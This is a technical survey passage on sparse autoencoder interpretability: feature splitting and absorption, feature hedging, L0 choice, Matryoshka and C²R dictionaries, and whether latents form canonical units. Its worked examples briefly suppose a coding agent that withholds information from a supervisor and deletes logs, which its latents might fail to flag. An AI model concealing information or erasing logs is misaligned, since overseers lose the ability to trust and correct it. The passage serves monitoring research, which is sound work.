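Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. In their one-layer model, a latent for base64 text (files encoded as strings of letters and digits) split into several narrower latents in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco latent in a dictionary of 1 million latents became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The new latents had similar directions to the old one, and each had a related but more specific meaning.

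Splitting is sometimes a harmless refinement. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for tokens starting with L in a Gemma Scope SAE, one for lowercase and one for capitals. They didn't consider this a problem in itself, since both latents were easy to find and either grouping could be useful.

Splitting does have costs. The model may use the general concept, and the dictionary may no longer have a latent for it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The direction for punctuation is then present only as a shared component of the specific latents. Splitting also uses up width. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that when a dictionary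 doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others covered familiar concepts more sparsely. (Feature manifolds can also produce many latents for one feature.)

### The latent that is silent on "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome kind of splitting by studying a task with a known answer for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope SAEs.

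One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's active tokens that really start with S) and recall (the share of S tokens on which it is active). The latent did not activate on "short", although the probe correctly identified the word's first letter and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

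The "short" latent also carried the spelling information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on this token, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off hurt the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent, and the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the S direction from the latent.

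They called this feature absorption. A general latent stays silent on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, and the specific latent supplies the general feature's direction. Someone who reads only the strongest examples of the S latent would miss the exception. Similarly, a latent for concealment in a coding agent might stay silent on log deletion because deleted logs have their own latent. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where such gaps would matter.

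A latent can stop responding to some of its inputs as the dictionary widens. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. Its counterpart in the dictionary with 1,000 latents did not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

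### Measuring absorption

The metric that Chanin and colleagues built counts only clear cases, in five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter.
2. Find the latents that together best detect the letter. Start with the best one and add another as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
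4. On each of these tokens, estimate how much switching off each active latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly assigned to the letter. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that neighbouring values give similar results.

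Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, varied greatly from letter to letter, and had no clear pattern across layers. Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

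The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores tokens on which several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent stays weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to the token that produces the answer. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because "short" always starts with S, while a specific behaviour implies a general goal much less reliably.

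### Why training favours absorption

Absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature implies another, as Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_2$ the direction of a specific one, such as "short". Both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and set the two latents' encoder and decoder directions to

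$$\text{enc}_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad \text{enc}_2 = f_2, \qquad \text{dec}_1 = f_1, \quad \text{dec}_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On a token with both features, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The general latent's activity is $1-\delta$ and the specific latent's is 1, so the decoder produces

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so the squared error gives training no reason to avoid absorption. The sparsity penalty gives it a reason to absorb. If the general feature occurs alone on a share $p_{10}$ of tokens and together with the specific one on a share $p_{11}$, the average sum of the activities is

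$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

Suppose the general feature occurs on 25% of tokens, and on a fifth of those the specific one occurs too.

| Features present | Share of tokens | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| general only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| both | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The sum of the activities also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25. This slightly overstates the reduction in the L1 penalty, because the absorbing latent's decoder direction has a length of $\sqrt{2}$. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, so the latent needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$ and the average sum is 0.27, which is still lower than the 0.30 without absorption.

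TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still lowers their reconstruction error by freeing one of their limited active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in an artificial test with a BatchTopK SAE.

Their other artificial tests show that a latent can be only partly silenced. When the general feature's strength varied between tokens, its latent had an activity of 1.00 on the feature alone, but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present and the general one was just as strong. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent was silent. Absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, with the general latent's activity at 0.67 on tokens with both. An unusually weak response on one kind of case can therefore be a sign of partial absorption.

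A related saving comes from combining independent features that often occur together. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and describe dictionaries that learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

### Narrow dictionaries mix correlated features

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens, but narrowing the dictionary can cause another fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that if a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, one latent becomes a mixture of both.

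The two features from the loss example show why. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, with the same direction for its encoder and decoder and no offsets. If the latent points along the general feature, it misses the specific feature on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it tilts about 13 degrees towards the specific feature, it reconstructs tokens with both features better and tokens with only the general feature slightly worse, and the average error falls to its minimum of 0.038. The latent then contains about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. The researchers found the same mixture when they trained a one-latent SAE on data with these frequencies.

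Negative correlations also cause hedging. When the second feature was less likely to occur alongside the first, the latent learned a negative component of the second. A stronger L1 penalty helped in a test with weakly positive correlation, but not with negative correlations or with features that imply one another, because in those cases the mixing doesn't make the latent active more often.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
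|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | squared error |
| Latents for the two features | both have one | only one has one |
| Relation between the features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | different | the same |
| Worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The hedging degree is the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions. The researchers used the decoder because absorption by a new latent should change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much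 greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but it hadn't reached zero at 65,536. Because even very wide dictionaries still miss features, some mixing is likely in any SAE for a large model.

### A wrong L0 also mixes features

An SAE can mix features when too many or too few latents are active, even if its dictionary has room for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial activations with 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of which were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 11 learned every feature correctly. At an L0 of 18, it learned many correct latents and some mixtures. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

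At low L0, training favors latents that mix features because they reduce the squared error. With only five latents active, the dictionary of correct features had an error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary of mixtures had an error of 2.73. If two features usually occur together, a latent that contains some of both recovers part of the one that the limit on active latents would otherwise leave out. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE from the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

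Below the correct L0, a dictionary whose latents mix features has lower reconstruction error than one that has every feature right, which weakens the case for choosing between dictionaries by their error at equal L0. That error is still a sound way to compare reconstructions, but slightly lower error at low L0 is poor evidence of better latents.

To find a suitable L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several values and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

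$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\text{dec}_i, \text{dec}_j)\right|$$

Latents that mix the same correlated features overlap more, so the average overlap between latents should be lowest near the correct L0. This held in the artificial data, and in Gemma 2 2B the L0 with the lowest average overlap coincided with the best results on probing with a few latents. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

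That conclusion depends on a language model having a correct L0. In the artificial data each feature was clearly present or absent, but real activations may contain many faint features, and how many count as present depends on the threshold chosen. The advice to avoid a very low L0 is safer than any exact value. It also fits the first-letter results, in which low-L0 SAEs had precise latents that missed many cases. The best F1 scores there came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

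The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and was raised to 11.

### Checking one concept in one dictionary

Investigators can adapt the first-letter procedure to a concept they have labels for. The numbers in the steps below are invented. They assume 10,000 tokens from a coding agent's transcripts, of which 1,000 involve withholding information from a supervisor.

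A linear reference probe, trained on other labelled tokens, recognises 950 of the 1,000. If no probe works, the test can't show whether the dictionary failed or the layer doesn't represent the concept linearly.

The best single latent is active on 600 of the 1,000 tokens and on 50 tokens outside that set, for an F1 score of 0.73.

Adding a second latent raises the F1 score by 0.10, to 0.83, and the pair covers 750 of the 1,000 tokens and 60 of the others. A third latent adds only 0.002. The gain from the second is far above the 0.03 threshold of Chanin and colleagues, so the concept has split into two latents that the investigator should read together.

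**Search the silent tokens.** Both latents are silent on 250 of the 1,000 tokens, and the probe recognises 210 of these. For each one, the investigator computes where the probe's direction comes from. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $e$ the reconstruction error, then

$$x \cdot w = b_{\text{dec}} \cdot w + \sum_i z_i\,(\text{dec}_i \cdot w) + e \cdot w$$

On one such token, the part of $x \cdot w$ beyond the constant offset might be 2.0. A latent for deleted log files contributes 1.4, other latents contribute 0.2, and the error contributes 0.4. This is a case of absorption. If the error had contributed most of the 2.0, the concept would be missing from the dictionary on that token, and reading more latents wouldn't help.

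If a single specific latent supplies most of the probe's direction on 140 of the 210 tokens, the absorption rate is 140/950, or about 15%. The other 70 tokens need a separate check, since several latents may together supply the direction, or it may be in the reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues suggest using the probe's direction this way as an alternative to switching off latents. The method works at every layer, doesn't require a task with a one-token answer, and lets the investigator count tokens on which the general latent is weakly active. But a direction can be present in the activation without the model using it, so the important cases still need an intervention.

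Without labels, the asymmetry between encoder and decoder can suggest where to look. In the two-feature example, the general and specific decoder directions overlap, but the general latent's encoder gives the specific latent's decoder direction a score of zero:

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

A pair of latents with this pattern is a candidate for absorption. Chanin and colleagues caution that such an asymmetry may have other causes.

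### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to keep general latents intact. They order the latents and train several nested dictionaries together, each containing all the smaller ones. In their main experiment the nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the squared errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

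Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. (The full loss also has a term that revives dead latents.)

In the two-feature example, suppose the general latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the specific latent only to a larger one. If the general latent doesn't fire when both features are present, the smallest dictionary misses both, and its average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.10. This setup therefore penalizes absorption, which ordinary training doesn't.

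On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. They needed one latent on average to detect a first letter, instead of three. However, they explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. They also scored better on probing, and as their width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, nearly all of their scores stayed stable or improved, while those of other designs often got worse. Their largest advantages were on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two metrics that Chanin's 2026 audit found unreliable.

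The smallest nested dictionary is narrow, so it hedges. In the example, it can lower its error from 0.05 to 0.038 by tilting the general latent towards the specific feature, and the nested loss does not prevent this. *Feature Hedging* reports more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones for this reason. It also reports that changing the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss can improve the balance between gaps and hedging, though both faults remain. A general latent in a Matryoshka SAE is therefore less likely to have gaps, but more likely to respond faintly to related concepts.

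### Penalising scattered activity across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, locate the cause of splitting and absorption in the way that ordinary sparsity rules treat each token separately. Nothing in these rules requires the same latent to represent the same concept on different tokens. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), adds a penalty computed over a batch of tokens:

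$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C}^2\text{R}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2 \left(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ contains latent $i$'s activations on all tokens in the batch, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert$ is its Euclidean norm. Latent $j(i)$ has the decoder direction closest to that of latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if that is negative. The penalty is therefore zero for latents with perpendicular directions, and for latents with similar directions it grows with their activations.

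The two-feature example shows how the batch changes the preference. Suppose that 20 of 100 tokens have only the general feature, 5 have both, and every decoder direction has length 1.

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activities (L1 penalty) | 30 | 27.1 |
| $\lVert Z_1 \rVert + \lVert Z_2 \rVert$ | 7.24 | 7.63 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, which favours absorption, the batch measure favours keeping the features separate. The factor $\rho^2$ strengthens this effect because it is zero for the two separate directions and 0.5 once the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

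Jin and colleagues describe a conditional theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption. The sum of the two norms rises with the degree of absorption only past a certain point, and below that point it slightly favours more absorption. The condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs the researchers checked. The median pair's turning point is at roughly a tenth of full absorption. The method doesn't depend only on this guarantee, because the factor $\rho^2$ also pushes similar decoder directions apart at any degree of absorption.

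Jin and colleagues compared C²R with Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and L0 values from 60 to 120. The table's Matryoshka figures come from Bussmann and colleagues at an L0 of 40, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Compared with a BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka | C²R |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 instead of 0.49 | lower, but higher than Matryoshka |
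| Latents per first letter | 1 instead of 3 | fewer, but more than Matryoshka |
| Reconstruction | 70% of variance instead of 72% | no measured damage to predictions |
| Extra training time | about 50% | negligible |

The two papers disagree somewhat about how much nesting harms the model's predictions. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs damaged predictions about as much as other designs, especially at larger L0 values. Jin and colleagues found a loss in prediction quality only for the Matryoshka SAEs, and full recovery for all the others. Full recovery is the top of the scale, though, so small differences between the other dictionaries wouldn't show, and they may still have caused some damage. The C²R penalty was also set to the largest tested strength that didn't harm reconstruction, and doubling it did cause harm.

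C²R also reduced absorption at layer 20 of two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Jin and colleagues haven't tested it on models larger than these, and they warn that it may suppress legitimate distinctions between features with moderately similar directions. They didn't test for hedging in their main evaluations, so it's unclear whether C²R avoids this fault, which nesting makes worse.

An investigator who can train a dictionary and wants to detect a general behaviour can accept the two points of explained variance lost to nesting. C²R is more attractive when accurate reconstruction matters most. Most investigators, however, must use SAEs that others have trained, and the absorption figures for both repairs come from tests on first letters. A concept such as concealment may behave differently, so it needs its own test whichever design produced the dictionary.

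## Deciding whether a group of latents stands for one concept

When a dictionary splits a concept across several latents, an investigator may want to group them and treat them as one concept. How far this is justified depends on whether there is a correct set of latents to find. If dictionaries approached one true list of features as they got wider, the investigator could train a wide one and look up the concept. Otherwise, any grouping is partly the investigator's choice and needs separate evidence. Researchers have argued for both positions.

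### Moving latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs do not find such a set.

They test completeness by stitching. They add the contribution of one latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow dictionary's reconstruction of the same activation, then check whether the error falls. If the narrow dictionary has no latent for a feature of strength 1, adding one removes a squared error of 1. If it already reconstructs a feature of strength 2, adding a duplicate latent doubles the reconstructed strength to 4 and raises the squared error from 0 to 4.

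Leask et al. (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents in a wider SAE by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in a narrower one. Adding a latent with a similarity below 0.7 to the narrower SAE usually lowered the reconstruction error, and they called these latents novel. Adding one above 0.7 usually raised the error, because it repeated something the narrower SAE already had. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

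One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, and that dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on tokens where the latent was active and 2.70 on other tokens.

Leask and colleagues count 657 novel latents in the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. That is 43% of the wider dictionary, more than the third that Bussmann and colleagues cite from them. Adding all 657 to the narrow dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two dictionaries' errors (2.72 and 2.22).

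Swapping latents closed the other half of the gap between the two dictionaries. The researchers linked latents across the dictionaries wherever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the narrow dictionary's latents in each linked group with the wide dictionary's. This lowered L0 on average, because the wide dictionary represented the same information with fewer active latents. Many groups showed ordinary splitting, with one narrow latent linked to several wide ones. In others, a single wide latent resembled several narrow ones, which splitting doesn't explain.

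### Dictionaries trained on dictionary directions

Leask and colleagues think that such latents are combinations, like a single latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate ones for the colour and the shape. To look for combinations in a trained dictionary, they took the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to reconstruct them with 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

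On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction, and together they explained 55% of the variance. The best four of 2,304 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would explain about 5%, so the latents share components. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. This suggests that wide dictionaries contain combinations of the latents in narrow ones.

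Shi and colleagues object that a meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's weights and doesn't test activations or interventions, so it doesn't show which units the model uses. But they also describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that supports the sceptics. The data came from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. SAE training can therefore favour many narrow latents even when nothing in the data corresponds to them.

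### Training runs that disagree

A canonical list should not depend on the random seed used for training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

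For an SAE with 32,768 latents on an MLP sublayer of the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared across seeds. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary still had no partner in the other eight.

Many unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, although its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A concept with no latent in one SAE may therefore have one in another trained on the same data. Open collections of SAEs can hide this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between them may partly come from the shared seed.

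*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a latent similar to each one studied will reappear in an independent run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents individually had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, but they were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared from run to run.

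A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose one run covers a three-dimensional subspace with latents along its three axes, and another covers it with

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

These three directions are also perpendicular, have length 1, and span the same space. But the highest similarity between a latent from one run and a latent from the other is 0.67, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

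This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for rare behaviour, because a latent active on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to an average, whatever its effect on that token.

### The case for one list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite position in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, and the features' directions differ enough for their strengths to be recovered. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation with fewer active entries. A shorter dictionary would need at least twice as many active entries on some inputs.

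Trained dictionaries are far too short to hold the whole list, so the theory also has to say what a short one learns. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$. According to what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, a dictionary of width $M$ recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > M} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. The principle assumes that the dictionary has $K$ active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature always accompanies another. As the dictionary widens, the sum shrinks and the dictionary recovers more features, starting with the most common.

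Intuitively, using one word for a combination is inefficient. If someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day, one word for the pair saves space. But describing a lone tree then takes two words, one for the pair and one for "without the pavement", and separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have taken no more space.

The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature falls as $i^{-s}$ with $s$ above 1, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with dictionary width $M$ as $M^{1-1/s}$. Making a dictionary 32 times as wide therefore multiplies that number by about 6 for $s = 2$, and by about 1.4 for $s = 1.1$. For $s$ below 1, like the exponents Michaud and colleagues measured among Gemma Scope latents, the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations, though, Peng and colleagues found that trained SAEs recovered far more features than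 the theorem guarantees.

The theory makes three predictions:

- Many latents in a narrow dictionary should have a match in every wider one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A wide enough dictionary should contain both a general feature and its specific cases.

The last prediction seems to contradict the evidence on splitting. Peng and colleagues explain it with a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one latent for the family, that latent is active for every pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for dog-and-pet and one for cat-and-pet, so neither stands for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can hold all three features, and one latent again stands for pets in general.

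Absorption doesn't prevent the return if the features' strengths vary enough. The case where it saves an active latent without losing accuracy assumed that both features always have the same strength. Suppose "pet" has strength 0.5 and "dog" has strength 1. A dog latent that carries the pet direction at full strength adds 1 along it, and the pet latent would need an activity of −0.5 to correct this. Activities can't be negative, so an error remains. With enough variation in strength, absorption always loses some accuracy, and a dictionary with active latents to spare gains nothing in exchange.

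### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 64 and then 128 as the width grew. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

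In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five wider dictionaries. Comparing the latents' activity on the texts instead of their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. In the 32,768-latent dictionaries, 48.5% and 38.9% of directions had a match in both wider ones. More common latents were more likely to have matches in the wider dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

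For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Pairs of these dictionaries shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Eight of the ten pairs of collections have some text in common, which may have raised the upper end of the SAEs' range, but it did little to raise the figures for principal components.

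The third test used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, cities and species. For each category, the researchers chose the single latent that detected it best on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level of the hierarchies, average scores were highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some general concepts disappeared at intermediate widths and came back at larger ones. The table groups words by their first two letters and gives the share of each group on which the best latent for "starts with a" was active in the Gemini dictionaries.

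| Width | Active latents | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", but the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the narrower dictionaries 128 active latents as well. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may mainly come from allowing too few active latents. This agrees with the theory's emphasis on sparsity but weakens the table as evidence that width alone recovers a lost concept.

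These are embedding models, and the theory still needs testing on activations inside chat models. An embedding summarises a finished text, while an activation describes one token in the middle of a computation. Even for embeddings, the general concept had to be relevant to the text. No width reliably detected a city's continent until the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the bare name.

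The match threshold is also loose, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If a specific latent has fully absorbed a general feature, its direction is an equal mixture of the specific and general features. Its similarity to the general feature is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, so it would count as a match. Peng and colleagues also compared activity, which gives some protection against this.

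### Where the two sides disagree

The findings that 43% of latents are new and that 70% persist are compatible, because the 43% is a share of the wide dictionary and the 70% is a share of the narrow one. In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, 879 of the wide latents resembled one of the 768 narrow ones, so every narrow latent could have a counterpart. Both sides agree that narrow dictionaries are incomplete.

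The figures for random seeds also fit together once the widths are side by side. All of them use a threshold of 0.7.

| SAE trained on | Width | Latents with a match in a second run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 3,072 | 94% | Leask and colleagues |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% | Peng and colleagues |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% | Peng and colleagues |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% | Peng and colleagues |
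| Pythia-160M, MLP sublayer | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP sublayer | 131,072 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

Width is only part of the explanation. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind that produced the 94% figure, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The matching rule matters less, since the share of matched latents barely changed when they replaced one-to-one pairing with the highest similarity to any latent.

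The recovery principle covers only common features, so many other features can be unstable without contradicting it. It is therefore little help in studying a rare concept.

The two sides do disagree about which dictionary holds the basic parts. Leask and colleagues decompose latents from wide dictionaries into latents from narrower ones, whereas Peng and colleagues write a "transform" latent from the 4,096-wide Gemini dictionary as a mixture of latents from the widest one, including those for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Neither decomposition shows which dictionary is more basic, because directions in one can often be written in terms of the other, and treating the widest dictionary's latents as the true features assumes the point in dispute.

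Sparsity might explain this conflict too. The GPT-2 dictionaries kept an L0 of about 42 to 44 while their width grew from 3,072 to 98,304, and under the theory a wide dictionary with too few active latents should learn combinations. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between the latents for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, where more latents were active. Training a meta-SAE on a wide GPT-2 dictionary with a higher L0 would test the explanation. If the Einstein latent still decomposed into "scientist" and "Germany", that would be evidence against the theory.

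Raising L0 isn't a safe remedy, however. Paulo and Belrose found that more active latents reduced agreement between seeds. In Peng and colleagues' own control, giving the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary 128 active latents instead of 32 cut the persistent share from 72.6% to 58.7%. The theory applies only with the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a language model, so its defenders can blame almost any failed prediction on a wrong L0.

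The evidence suggests that most training runs find a shared core of common features, but it doesn't justify treating a single latent as the model's own unit for a rare concept. A group of latents chosen and tested for that concept is a better unit.

### Assembling a feature family

A feature family is a group of latents that together cover one broader concept. To build one, the investigator first splits labelled examples of the concept into a selection half and a test half, keeping each transcript whole so that near-identical tokens don't land in both.

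To find the first candidates, the investigator can take a general latent from a narrow dictionary and collect the latents from a wider one that have similar decoder directions, as in stitching. The similarity threshold has to be set for the dictionaries being compared, since it was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. This step can miss most of a family. For example, the latents for different word beginnings in the widest Gemini dictionary are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a median similarity of 0.008.

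Joint activity finds some of the members that similarity misses, although the specific members of a family rarely share a token. A passage about hash browns is seldom also about mashed potatoes, so the two latents have to be linked through a general latent that is active on both. Peng and colleagues extracted such links from their widest Gemini dictionary. Let $n_P$ and $n_C$ be the numbers of texts on which the candidate parent and child are active, and $n_{PC}$ the number on which both are. They kept a pair if $n_{PC}$ was at least 100 and

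- the parent was active on at least 70% of the child's texts, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for $n_{PC}/n_C$;
- the child was active on at most half of the parent's texts, so $n_{PC}/n_P \leq 0.5$;
- the parent was at least five times as common on the child's texts as on texts in general.

Suppose that in 10 million texts the parent is active on 20,000, the child on 1,000, and both on 900. The parent is then active on 90% of the child's texts, with a lower bound of 88%, and the child is active on 4.5% of the parent's. The parent is also 450 times as common on the child's texts as it is overall, so the pair passes. The rule produced 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns.

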